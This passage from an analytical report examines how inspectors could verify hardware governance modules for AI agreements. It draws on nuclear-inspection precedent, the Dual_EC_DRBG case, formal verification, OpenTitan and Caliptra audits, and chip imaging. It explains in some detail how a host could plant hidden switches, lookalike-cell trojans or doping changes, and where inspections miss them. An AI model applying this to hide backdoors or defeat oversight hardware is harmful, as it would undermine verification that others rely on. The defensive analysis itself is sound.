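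Openness is not enough, because the host may not build what the documents describe, so Geelhood and colleagues also list random selection, seals and private testing. When they wrote, the United States had no prototype instrument with an information barrier that met their standard.

### Comparing electronics with a trusted reference

In Brotz's framework, the inspector checks each stage of development against the one before, using either an exact or a functional comparison. In an exact comparison, the inspector looks for any difference from a trusted version, for example by comparing an installed program bit by bit with a reference copy. In a functional comparison, no trusted version exists yet, so the inspector has to work out what the new item does and whether it does anything extra. Checking a circuit board's layout against its schematic is a functional comparison, because many different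 layouts could correctly implement the same schematic.

Exact comparisons can leave very little uncertainty, while functional comparisons usually leave some doubt even when everything seems to match. The inspector would therefore do the difficult functional comparison once, during development, and use the result as the reference for quick exact comparisons before each later use. Any hidden function that the first check missed would become part of the trusted reference and pass every later check.

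Brotz wrote in 2019 that many tools for functional comparison were still research projects or did not exist. His list of useful tools covers software, FPGA configurations and circuit boards, but not the inside of a custom chip. He proposes measuring how often a tool accepts faithful versions of a design and how often it catches modified ones. One organisation could make the modifications and another could test for them blind. The resulting detection rate would apply to the kinds of modification the first organisation thought of, which might not include those a determined host would use.

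### Testing with random settings

An inspector who cannot guess the trigger might still activate a hidden switch by chance. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried this with a radiation detector in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*. Fuzz testing looks for software bugs by feeding a program random inputs to see whether it fails. In their version, the inspector runs a secret sequence of random settings on an untampered instrument and records the results. The instrument then goes to the host for certification. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences.

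Radioactive decay is random, so two honest runs never match exactly. The researchers divided the detected gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels and compared each pair of measurements with the formula

χ²/ν = (1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

where *p* and *p′* are a channel's counts in the first and second measurements, and the sum covers all channels. Ordinary random variation gives a result near 1. For example, a channel with 400 counts the first time and 428 the second contributes about 0.95 to the sum, while 400 and 480 contribute 7.3. The inspector raises an alarm if any pair of measurements exceeds a chosen threshold.

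The researchers made 100 measurements of 30 seconds each with a caesium source, changing the detector's settings at random, and then tried two attacks. Both altered a widely used software library and left the detector's own analysis program untouched, so a check of that program alone would have missed them.

In one attack, the host has removed a tenth of the nuclear material from a warhead and knows that the inspection will take place between 2 and 3 p.m. During that hour, the altered software duplicates about 10% of the detected gamma rays to hide the loss. The test set the instrument's clock to random times between 1 and 4 p.m., so the attack ran during about a third of the measurements. With a threshold of 2, 38 of the 100 measurements raised an alarm, and none did when the software was unaltered.

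The other attack adds or removes counts whenever the total differs from the one the host expects. Random settings often changed the total, which triggered the attack, and 70 of the 100 measurements exceeded the threshold. But the researchers had raised the threshold to 4, probably because the detector had drifted between runs, and one measurement from the untampered detector still exceeded it. They suspect a start-up effect caused this. Under their rule, that one measurement would have been enough to accuse an honest host.

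The attacks were also easy to activate. If the first attack had been active for one minute instead of an hour, tests at 100 random times over three hours would have missed it roughly half the time. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might activate only when the detector recognises weapons material, in which case tests with caesium would never reveal it. They also expect the method to be of limited use with information barriers, which reduce a measurement to one to six bits of output.

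A more basic difficulty with host-built equipment is that the experiment assumes the inspector starts with an untampered instrument. If the host had built the switch in from the beginning, both runs would include it and the results would match. The inspector would need to take the first results from an instrument known to be clean, such as one the inspector had built to the joint design.

### What inspectors have done under a treaty

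New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, involved much simpler measurements than those planned for Mayak. A missile may carry decoys or ballast beside its warheads, and *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an American commentary, explains that these did not count towards the limit. The host could use a neutron detector to show that such an object was not nuclear, so the detector did not have to measure the secret properties of a warhead.

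The host could use its own detectors for this only if both sides agreed. The terms in the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* resemble parts of the Los Alamos procedure. The host first had to provide one item of each model for purchase or examination, with documents on its design, and the inspecting side had 30 days to accept or refuse. The host would then bring one to three sets to each point of entry into the country. Inspectors could partly disassemble them without damaging them, while the host watched, and seal them in containers. On later visits they could spend up to four hours checking one set, which they chose if the host had brought more than one.

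The checks were basic. Inspectors took two readings of the natural background radiation, and the detector passed if they differed by no more than 30% of their average. Otherwise, a third reading had to come within 30% of the closer of the two. In another test, normally done no more than once every two years, inspectors placed a small neutron source one metre from the detector and accepted a difference of up to 15% from the reading in the previous such test. These checks would expose a broken detector but not one with a hidden switch. Vavrek and colleagues likewise describe authentication under New START as mainly functional, with little or no testing of the counter's software for tampering.

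Inspectors also used equipment from their own side. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia designed the first generation of American detectors in the late 1980s for an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and that these were later approved for New START. Sandia later supplied a new model, which American inspectors took to Russia. The host had opportunities to tamper with such equipment, because it could examine it before an inspection and stored it between visits, but inspectors did not have to trust an instrument that the host had built.

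The evidence for the stricter procedures therefore comes from exercises and demonstrations. The United States demonstrated an instrument with an information barrier at Los Alamos in August 2000. One lesson was that faulty software is hard to fix when the barrier hides the data. Vavrek and colleagues mention two later efforts by a partnership of four countries, an exercise called LETTERPRESS in 2020 and a demonstration of data authentication in 2022. Vavrek and colleagues still called authentication an open problem in 2024. Cooperating governments can learn from such tests whether a procedure is workable, but they learn less about whether it would defeat a hostile state that had spent years preparing to cheat.

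### Conditions for the nuclear approach

For these methods to give an inspector good reason to trust a host-built instrument, several conditions have to hold:

- The host wants the agreement to work, or at least wants it enough to accept design changes and intrusive checks. The inspector can refuse to use equipment that fails them.
- The inspector has the complete design, and it is simple enough to understand. MacArthur and colleagues rule out both unexplained components and secret keys, although a governance module has to keep a private key in order to sign its reports.
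- The host makes spare copies and commits itself to them before it learns which ones the inspector will examine.
- The inspector can take copies home and, if necessary, destroy them. This requires that the copies contain no secrets.
- The examination can actually detect the alteration. Random selection achieves nothing if the inspector takes home an altered chip and cannot tell it from a good one.
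- The copy in use remains the same as the copy examined, through storage, repair and software changes. Either the inspector watches it, or seals and cameras reliably reveal interference.
- The instrument cannot tell a test from a real measurement.
- The number of instruments is small enough, or the budget large enough, for the inspector to repeat the checks whenever custody lapses.

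## What joint and open design can show

To authenticate equipment as nuclear inspectors do, an inspector needs a complete design it can understand. The FlexHEG reports call for an open design, but people often confuse openness with two other properties. A design is open if anyone can read it. It is joint if both states made or at least approved every design choice. It is verified if someone has proved mathematically that it meets a written specification.

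A design can have one of these properties without the others. Petrie and Aarne mention small processors inside Nvidia's accelerators whose security logic appears to be formally verified, although the designs are generally proprietary. Anyone can read the design of OpenTitan, a security chip that Google developed with outside partners, but it came from a commercial project rather than talks between rival states. Two states could design a module together and show it to nobody else.

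### Adopting a design or making a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard that uses existing technology and is only better than nothing. For a permanent standard, the body could establish trust in an existing design or have the rival states develop a new one. They also consider designs in which each bloc supplies a part.

An existing design would be cheaper and quicker to adopt, but Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial security hardware would be good enough. Companies usually design it to resist attackers weaker than a state, they rush to release it before their competitors, and few customers can judge how secure it is. The security functions may also be so tightly connected to a company's main processor that other manufacturers could not copy them separately. Aarne and Petrie think non-profit open projects such as OpenTitan, Caliptra and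 seL4 largely avoid these problems, but they note that such projects typically have little money.

They believe that a detailed international review could probably settle most doubts about an existing open design, but that a very suspicious state might still insist on a new one. The best choice may differ between components. Reviewers can check the guarantee processor's logic and firmware after somebody else has written them. A secure enclosure is harder to check after the fact, and existing enclosures may not be good enough, so the case for a new joint design is strongest for the enclosure.

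Neither route is quick. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers still have to work out how to produce thoroughly vetted, open-source hardware designs for several basic security functions, and how to persuade the makers of leading AI chips to adopt them. OpenTitan took about seven years to reach a commercial product, according to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), and its developers were not rivals. At that pace, two states that started in late 2026 would finish around 2033, although they could save time by reusing parts of existing designs.

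### A public standard with unexplained constants

Even a short public design can contain a weakness that no reader can confirm. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for turning a secret number into a long series of random-looking numbers. Aarne and Petrie cite it as one of two American encryption standards that people suspect the National Security Agency (NSA) of deliberately weakening.

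The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together by a special rule. A computer can quickly multiply a point by a very large whole number. Given only the original point and the result, however, nobody knows a practical way to recover the number. The generator repeats three steps:

1. It starts with a secret number *s*.
2. It calculates *sQ* and releases most of the result as its output.
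3. It calculates *sP* and uses the result as the secret number for the next round.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can work out *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

This gives the next secret number, and with it all the generator's later output. In one version, the generator withholds 16 bits of each output, so the person would first have to try up to 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, possibilities, which a computer can do easily.

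Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. The standard printed *P* and *Q* but did not show how they were chosen. Some number *d* exists for any such pair of points, but nobody can tell from the standard whether someone knows it. NIST advised against using the method in 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and later withdrew it. The public still has no proof that the NSA knew *d*.

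If governance modules used a generator like this one, a host that knew *d* might need only a small amount of output to predict their session keys and random checks.

The case also shows how a state could plant a flaw that only it can exploit. If both states use the same module, planting an ordinary flaw is risky, because the rival might find it and use it to cheat too. A flaw of the Dual_EC_DRBG type would avoid this risk, because the rival could discover that the flaw was possible and still not know *d*.

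The other standard that Aarne and Petrie mention, the Data Encryption Standard (DES) of the 1970s, also contained unexplained constants. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack on such ciphers and found that the constants made DES unusually resistant to it. The designers had known about the attack and kept it secret. (The NSA's critics had better grounds for complaining about DES's short key.) An unexplained choice is therefore not proof of sabotage, but DES also shows that a government may know about an attack many years before outsiders do.

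Two states could choose constants so that neither controls the result. Each would pick a random number, send the other a hash of it, and reveal the number only after both hashes had arrived. A public formula would then turn the two numbers into *Q*. With a suitable formula, neither state would know *d*.

### Flaws planted during joint design

Most design choices can't be made at random, because the options differ in cost, heat and reliability. Aarne and Petrie therefore want the designers to justify each choice in detail. If a state insists on a feature but cannot explain why it is better than the alternatives, the other state has reason to suspect a hidden motive. Aarne and Petrie expect the two states to settle on choices that worry neither.

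Petrie and Aarne's companion report is less reassuring, warning that a state under inspection may help design the module and introduce subtle weaknesses, particularly in complex components that resist formal verification. Its examples include the enclosure with a planted weakness to lasers and an interlock in which electrical activity in one part of the circuit can disturb another part under specific conditions. The interlock's logic could still be correct, because the weakness would be in the circuit's physical layout.

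Asking for reasons is a good way to expose a pointless design choice, but a competent saboteur would look for a choice that can be justified. For example, an accelerator can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so an engineer could truthfully argue that a thinner enclosure wall or a wider air channel would cool it better. The same change might make the chip easier to reach with a laser or a probe, and the other state's engineers might accept the argument without noticing.

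The states could draw lots between options that are about equally good, so that a state that had prepared a weakness in one option could not count on that option being chosen. Petrie and Aarne also recommend that outside specialists try to break the enclosure before anyone relies on it. But they would find only the attacks they thought of, and given the history of DES, neither state could assume that its rival knew no others.

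### What a mathematical proof covers

The states can get much stronger evidence about the module's software and logic. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification and prove that a program or circuit design satisfies it for every possible input. Suppose the design contained the circuit that halves a module's count after receiving a secret number. Testing would almost certainly miss it, but an attempt to prove that the reported count is always correct would fail.

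The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, an open-source operating-system kernel. A kernel is the central program that controls what other programs on a computer can do. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that seL4's code, slightly under 10,000 lines, does only what its specification allows. The work took roughly 20 person-years. They later extended the proof to the machine code on some processors.

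The proof is public and a computer can check every step, so a suspicious state can verify it on its own machines instead of relying on an auditor. The state would still have to trust the proof-checking program and make sure that the specification describes what it wants.

This last task is important because a proof shows only that a design meets its specification. Engineers could prove that a program implements Dual_EC_DRBG exactly as the standard describes, but someone who knew *d* could still predict its output. A governance module's specification would have to forbid such leaks as well as require correct counts.

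The seL4 proof also assumes that the processor works as documented. If a factory altered the processor, the proof would remain valid but would no longer describe what the machine does. The proof does not cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, which in a governance module would include the program that checks the agreement's rules. A proof about the module's logic also would not show whether its enclosure can keep out a laser.

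### How far OpenTitan and Caliptra have been tested

OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust, components that check a device's firmware when it starts and hold the keys for its attestations. They are closer than seL4 to what a guarantee processor would need, but the public evidence for both comes mainly from testing and review.

Chromebooks containing OpenTitan's first chip, Earl Grey, were on sale by March 2026. Nuvoton makes the chip, and Google expected to start using it in data centres later that year. Google calls the design work "design verification", which in the chip industry usually means extensive testing. More than 40,000 tests run every night, covering over 90% of the code and of the planned functions.

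That is a high standard for a commercial chip, but a line of code counts as covered once it has run, even if it has not been tested with every value. In the halving example, every test would run the line that compares incoming data with the secret number. None would run the line that halves the count, which could be among the few per cent that the tests do not cover. Someone reading the open code might notice that line unless its author had disguised it well.

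The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC has also tested finished OpenTitan chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attempts to extract keys or disrupt the chip with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and precise measurements. According to the institute's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*, this work led to several improvements in the chip's defences. Neither account lists the individual weaknesses.

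Fraunhofer AISEC worked with the design teams from Google, Nuvoton and lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan. It examined whether an outsider could break into the chip, and its accounts do not describe a search for anything the manufacturer might have added. A rival state would therefore want to run its own tests. It could start with OpenTitan's public collection of tests for physical attacks, which lets other laboratories repeat the published measurements.

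Caliptra is especially relevant to AI because it is built into larger chips. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes it as a block of circuitry and firmware for data-centre processors, including GPUs and TPUs. Microsoft hired the security company NCC Group (2023) to assess it in August and September 2023. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* identifies 26 vulnerabilities, which Caliptra's developers had addressed by the time of publication.

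MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, have since identified 34 security-relevant bugs in the version of Caliptra's core firmware released in March 2026. Caliptra's developers fixed all of them in the following months. This firmware has about 37,000 lines of code, nearly four times as many as seL4 had in 2009. The continuing discoveries show that one favourable audit is weak evidence that a design of this size contains no serious flaw, accidental or planted, though they do not mean that Caliptra is unusually poor.

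### Whether publication helps attackers

Publishing a design also lets attackers study it, and companies that make secure enclosures often prefer to keep their methods private. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, four devices on sale had the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for cryptographic equipment. The makers, IBM and Private Machines, had disclosed little about how the devices resist tampering. Petrie and Aarne think such secrecy is common because attackers have a greater advantage in hardware security than in cryptography.

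The objection is weaker for a governance module, because the most capable attacker is likely to be the host. A host that helped design the module or manufactures it already has the drawings, so keeping the design from the public would do nothing to stop it from cheating.

Publication would also let people with no stake in the agreement read the design. If only two rivals can read it, a state that finds a flaw may keep it secret for its own use. An independent researcher is more likely to report it. Third countries that depend on the agreement could examine the module without relying on either rival.

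Publication would also help criminals and states outside the agreement, who might want to steal an AI model from a data centre or sabotage its chips and would not otherwise have the drawings. The host has to consider this when it certifies the module. But secrecy is a poor long-term defence for a device that many people in two countries would design, make and inspect.

AI systems have made it cheaper for both defenders and attackers to search open designs for bugs. MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third open project, with a description of what each project was supposed to protect. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs, although this total counts some bugs more than once. Five were in the hardware code for OpenTitan's Earl Grey chip, and the search that found them cost about $146.

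The agents found only 10 of the 34 Caliptra bugs that developers later fixed when they used one AI model, and 17 when they used another. When MacDonald and colleagues searched the same firmware five times with the same model, 16 of the 25 distinct problems they found appeared in only one search. A state could reasonably pay for many searches with different models, but it could not treat a search that found nothing as proof that the design had no bugs.

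These bugs were also accidental, whereas a saboteur would try to plant one that reviewers miss. MacDonald and colleagues suggest measuring how well reviewers catch planted bugs by adding realistic ones to copies of the projects, but in early trials the AI models often refused to write them. The researchers also mention earlier work in which language models found planted bugs in competition chip designs by comparing versions, without reasoning about security. An inspector reviewing a new joint design would have no clean version to compare it with.

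Even experts may disagree about whether the agents' findings are security flaws. When Caliptra's maintainers separately judged the same 56 findings, they agreed only about half the time. One reviewer often rejected findings about a missing safeguard when an attacker could not exploit that gap alone. The maintainers were colleagues with no reason to protect a planted flaw, so two rival states would probably find it harder to agree.

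The timing of publication matters because nobody can repair a faulty circuit after manufacture. MacDonald and colleagues withheld the details of the new bugs while developers worked on repairs, partly because some deployed chips might never get one. The two states could publish the complete design well before production, when fixing a flaw only requires changing the files. If someone later found a flaw that couldn't be fixed, the states could share it with each other first and delay wider publication. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) announces a second-generation chip meant to withstand AI-assisted attacks, partly by limiting the damage from memory-handling errors.

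### From the published design to the finished chip

Even if Chinese engineers helped choose every part of an American-built module, read all its code and checked a proof that it counts operations correctly, the American factory could still add a circuit that halves the count. The open design gives Beijing a reference to compare the chip with, but by itself it is not evidence that the factory followed the design.

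To make that comparison, Beijing needs a chip as well as a design. lowRISC notes that Earl Grey chips are not sold on the open market, so most outsiders who wanted to examine one would have to remove it from a Google product. An agreement on governance modules would have to give inspectors a right to samples of the chips.

The published design also has to be detailed enough to compare with the shapes that a microscope shows in the chip's finished layers. An open chip project may publish only the hardware code, which doesn't specify those shapes. The layout does, but it depends on standard cells and other ready-made blocks that factories normally supply under confidentiality agreements. The two states would therefore have to get the inspector access to the final layout and the factory's cell library, as Geelhood and colleagues wanted for custom chips in nuclear instruments.

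## Checking a finished chip against its published design

Suppose Beijing has received everything it asked for from an American factory: the guarantee processor's source code, netlist and final layout, the factory's cell library, and a few finished chips. Its engineers can compare each form of the design with the next and look for changes. A computer can check the early steps, but checking the silicon against the layout requires a microscope or another instrument, and the result depends on how much detail the instrument can show.

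| What the inspector compares | How | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and netlist | Equivalence-checking software | Mathematical proof |
| Netlist and layout | Software that reads the circuit back from the drawn shapes | Exact comparison, if the cell library is correct |
| Layout and finished chip | Imaging, supported by electrical tests | Measurement |
| Approved and installed firmware | Hashes, or a direct reading of the memory | Exact comparison, if the chip reports honestly |
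| Private key and the promise that no copy exists | Supervision while each chip gets its key | Procedure |

### The steps a computer can check

Chip companies already use equivalence checking to catch mistakes made by their design software. A digital circuit consists largely of registers, which hold values, and logic gates, which calculate the next values. The checking program pairs each register in the source code with one in the netlist. It then proves that the gates feeding the two registers give the same result for every possible input. If the design software had inserted a circuit that halves a module's count, the proof would fail at the register that holds the count.

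Another standard program identifies the transistors and wires in the layout's drawn shapes, lists how they connect, and checks that list against the netlist. The inspector also has to confirm that each standard cell performs the function its label gives. A library usually has only hundreds of cell types, so engineers could examine the drawing of each type once.

Baker and colleagues mention a more direct alternative, rerunning the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. They point out that two runs may differ, because the software takes shortcuts to save time, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Designing a guarantee processor would take much less computing power, and its designers could record their settings so that others could repeat the run. If the software itself adds a trojan, the same trojan will appear in both layouts,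 but an independent equivalence check would still expose it.

Both comparisons treat the circuit as a network of ideal switches, so they could miss a component that matters only for its electrical behaviour, such as a wire close enough to another to disturb its signal. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to confirm separately that the layout has no such analogue additions. Factories also adjust the layout's shapes before making masks, to allow for the blurring of light at small scales, and fill empty areas with unused metal. The two states would have to agree which of these changes are legitimate.

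### Hardware design attestation

Baker and colleagues use the term "hardware design attestation" for the problem of deciding whether a scanned chip matches its source code. They list it among the open research problems in verifying AI agreements.

Inspecting a chip is easier if both states have approved its layout before production, because software can then predict what each part of the chip should look like and flag the parts that differ. Without a trusted layout, an inspector would have to reconstruct the netlist from images of the chip. Companies do this to investigate failed chips or support lawsuits over intellectual property, but every wire the reconstruction software misreads will look like a possible trojan.

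Baker and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors in large numbers of chips by removing and scanning the layers of a random sample, overseeing manufacture, or both. They describe all of this as technically challenging. An inspector who found a backdoor could refuse the hardware, revoke its keys, or rely on other methods of verification.

The scan has to cover more than the security circuit. Baker and colleagues warn that a chip could contain a genuine open-source root of trust as a decoy that does not control the rest of the chip. If the module is separate, the inspector would also have to check the circuit board, in case another chip is doing the signing.

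Scans of the accelerator could also help detect whether a host has understated how fast its accelerators are, which would make a large training run look smaller. Baker and colleagues suggest using the scanned circuit to work out how many operations the chip can perform per clock cycle, and measuring the clock's speed separately, for example from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

### An experiment on four chips

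A scanning electron microscope uses a beam of electrons instead of light and can show much smaller details than an optical microscope. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues used one to look for altered cells in four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre (nm) processes. These numbers identify generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer processes with denser circuits.

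One team chose ten changes at random positions on each chip. In four places it replaced a filler cell, which only takes up empty space, with a working logic cell. In the other six it replaced one type of logic cell with another. A second team had to find the changes without knowing where they were.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers altered the design files because nobody can rearrange the cells of a finished chip. Software that looks for mismatches between the chip and the file works the same way whichever one has changed.

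The second team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layers were visible, which destroyed the chip. The team then took several thousand overlapping pictures. Software aligned these with the layout, cut out an image of each cell, and compared it with a reference image of the same cell type.

The team found all 16 added cells, with 21 false alarms. The table shows the results for replaced cells. The last two columns come from Dorschel and colleagues, who analysed the same images with a new method in 2026.

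| Process | Cells on the chip | Time at the microscope | Replaced cells found, 2023 | False alarms, 2023 | Replaced cells found, 2026 | False alarms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

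A few hundred false alarms are manageable, because a person can look at each flagged cell. Dust and debris caused many of them. On the 28 nm chip, according to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair could hide a whole row of cells. An inspector could settle most doubtful cases by opening a second chip, because any change the host made to the masks will appear in the same place on both chips, whereas dust will have landed in different places.

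These results are encouraging for an inspector looking for a hidden switch. A circuit that recognises a secret 128-bit number all at once needs at least 43 ordinary logic cells with up to four inputs each. A 64-bit number would need only 21, and a tester trying a billion numbers a second would still take 585 years to try them all. Even if the microscope missed half of the altered cells, as the 2023 method did with replaced cells at 28 nm, the chance of missing all 21 would be about one in two million, assuming the misses were independent.

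The pictures showed the cells but not the layers of wiring above them. To look for altered wiring, an inspector would have to remove and photograph those layers one at a time. That takes longer, and this experiment did not test it. A saboteur would also not choose cells at random, so the misses might not be independent.

### Cells that look alike

Dorschel and colleagues wanted to know whether poor images or the cells themselves caused the three misses at 28 nm. They focused on vias, the small vertical connections between layers, which appear as bright spots in the images. For each type of cell, they combined images of up to 50 copies and kept only the spots that appeared in most of them, to filter out most of the dust and noise.

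They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but did different things. The score for each pair was

similarity = vias that line up ÷ all vias in the two cells

In one of their examples, two cells have 16 vias in total and 12 of them line up, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means the patterns are identical.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nm. The 28 nm library had five pairs that scored 1, while the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each had one and the 65 nm library had none. Better pictures would therefore not have solved the whole problem. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike in newer processes, although they had only one library from each generation and none newer than 28 nm. Leading AI accelerators use processes several generations newer.

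Most of the lookalikes are logical opposites. For example, a buffer passes a signal unchanged and an inverter flips it, but the two can have the same pattern of vias. Dorschel and colleagues call these pairs "invisible inversions". Their new method found all the replaced cells in the original experiment because the random changes had not involved such pairs. When they tested it on the five identical pairs at 28 nm, it missed a very high proportion of the swaps.

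To find out what a saboteur could do with these pairs, the researchers altered designs for a small open-source processor. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges, with no change to the wiring. They verified this in simulation and did not manufacture the altered chips. In a guarantee processor, such a fault might let an unapproved program read the private key.

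Testing would easily reveal this trojan because it is always active. A tester would only need to run an ordinary program that tries to read protected memory. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that adding a secret trigger would take more skill and many more replaced cells. The host would have to either build the whole trigger from lookalikes that happen to be in useful places or add cells and wires that a microscope could show.

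Imaging therefore finds much of what testing misses, such as the extra circuitry of a hidden switch, while testing is good at finding small faults that are always present. To evade both, a host would look for a small, always-present change that tests do not reveal. The random number generator is an obvious place for one, because no single output is right or wrong, and the host might make the output predictable without making it look any less random.

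### Changes that leave the pattern intact

If a factory alters the doping of a transistor, every cell, via and wire stays where the layout puts it, so neither the 2023 nor the 2026 method would be likely to reveal it. Dorschel and colleagues excluded such changes from their study. They cite earlier work in which researchers made doping differences visible with an electron microscope, but they expect getting uniformly good images this way across a whole chip to be costly and difficult. An inspector might use the technique only on the random number generator and the circuits that handle keys.

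Other trojans rely on the electrical behaviour of a very small component rather than on a group of logic cells, and their triggers can be much smaller than a circuit that recognises a long number. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspectors could find even these by removing the layers from selected parts of the chip. This evidence is weaker than a blind test like Puschner and colleagues', and inspectors would first have to know which parts to select.

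### X-rays

X-rays pass through a chip, so they can in principle show all of its layers without any being removed. The sharpest images come from ptychography, in which researchers move a sample through an X-ray beam in small, overlapping steps, record how it scatters the beam, and calculate an image from the patterns. They can build a three-dimensional image by repeating this from many angles.

Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a Swiss team has used this method to distinguish details as small as 4 nm, compared with about 15 nm before. The team's sample came from a commercial processor made in a 7 nm process, so the method can work on much newer chips than those in the electron-microscope experiment.

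But the sample was less than 5 micrometres wide, about a twentieth of the width of a human hair, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. The team cut it out with an ion beam, and collecting the data took 40 hours at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. One square millimetre of a chip contains 40,000 squares 5 micrometres wide, so imaging it at the same rate would take more than 180 years. The researchers think an improved synchrotron could in theory reduce the 40 hours to one, but each square millimetre would still take about four and a half years. The method is therefore better suited to examining a few suspicious places than to searching a whole chip.

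Cutting out a sample for imaging also destroys the chip. *Pushing the capabilities of high-resolution X-ray 3D imaging* describes laminography, which avoids this by laying the chip flat and turning it in a beam that strikes it at an angle. Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues (2021) showed that such images can correctly reveal how the wires connect. But the beam never passes through the chip from the side, so some of the chip's structure in depth is unclear. In *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023), features running from layer to layer in a 16 nm chip remained ambiguous after 2,000 scans.

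Few inspectorates would have a synchrotron, so a machine that fits in an ordinary laboratory would be more useful. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one at NIST, the American standards agency. The machine imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, a task that had taken about 240 hours with an earlier detector. It could distinguish details of 75 to 80 nm, enough to show wires 160 nm wide.

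The researchers had first thinned the circuit to six layers with a combined thickness of 3.3 micrometres. At that thickness, 1,200 cubic micrometres covers about 360 square micrometres of chip, and scanning a full square millimetre would take more than three years. Fonseca and colleagues think that less than two hours of data would have given a similar picture, in which case a square millimetre would take under eight months. Commercial X-ray machines usually show details of 300 nm to 1 micrometre. The electron microscope in the 2023 experiment covered about a square millimetre of a much denser chip in 36 hours. It therefore remains more practical for a search, although its pictures showed only the lowest layers.

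### Infrared light through the back

Silicon blocks visible light but lets some infrared through. If a chip's packaging leaves the back of the silicon exposed, an inspector can photograph the circuit through it with an infrared camera. The chip still works afterward, and the method is fast and cheap enough that an inspector could check every module before it goes into service.

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, an independent hardware designer, developed this approach in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023). He proposes using infrared images to rule out large additions to a chip and electronic self-tests to check finer details. Dorschel and colleagues also note that infrared imaging is non-destructive but limited in resolution.

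The wavelength of the infrared light is about one micrometre, which makes much smaller details hard to distinguish. In the 2023 experiment, the average cell took up about 4.6 square micrometres on the 90 nm chip and 0.66 on the 28 nm chip, the area of a square about 0.8 micrometres across. An infrared camera could show that a block of memory was in the wrong place or that the host had fitted a different chip, but it could not identify individual cells at 28 nm, let alone count their vias.

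Designers can make cells easier to recognise. Dorschel and colleagues mention proposals to add tiny metal structures that give each type of cell its own appearance in infrared light, and to put reflective or similar optical features in filler cells. The filler-cell features could help expose a host that had replaced those cells with working logic. A manufacturer that knew about the markings might copy them onto its own additions, so inspectors would still need the electron microscope.

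### Electrical tests

Even a dormant trojan draws a little current, and its connections can slightly slow the signals it monitors. In side-channel testing, an inspector measures a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing and compares the measurements with those from a chip known to be good. The test takes little time and does not damage the chip.

Small trojans are hard to detect this way because no two chips are exactly alike. A trigger of 43 cells on a chip with 1.5 million would be about 0.003% of the cells, and the normal variation in leakage current between chips from one factory is much larger than that. The inspector can focus on one part of the chip at a time or average many measurements, but the variation may still hide a small trojan. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using such tests routinely because they are cheap, but not as a substitute for imaging. They did not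 try the tests on their own trojans, and they assume that detection would be very difficult.

The inspector also needs a chip known to be good. If the host made all the chips, the inspector could measure several electrically and then take them apart under the microscope. If the inspector finds nothing wrong, the earlier measurements become the reference for chips that go into service. Comparing chips with this reference could reveal a substituted chip or a large difference between batches, but not a change that the inspector missed under the microscope.

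### Firmware and keys

The inspector can check firmware by its hash, as with the nuclear instruments, but only if the chip reports the hash accurately. Baker and colleagues point out that in a secure start-up, the first piece of firmware reports its own hash, so malicious firmware could report the hash of a clean version. They suggest physically examining only the memory holding the small program that runs first. If that program is genuine, it can check everything that loads after it.

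Many chips keep this first program in read-only memory filled during manufacture. This helps the inspector, because the program is part of the circuit layout and the host cannot later replace it electronically. But nobody can correct it either. Baker and colleagues mention a flaw in the start-up memory of Apple devices that no software update could repair. Two states would therefore have good reason to keep the program very short and prove it correct before production.

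The inspector also has to know the correct hash. Baker and colleagues propose that the two states create it together by simulating a proper start-up on a mutually trusted computer that keeps each side's secrets. If the firmware is open, each state can calculate the hash alone.

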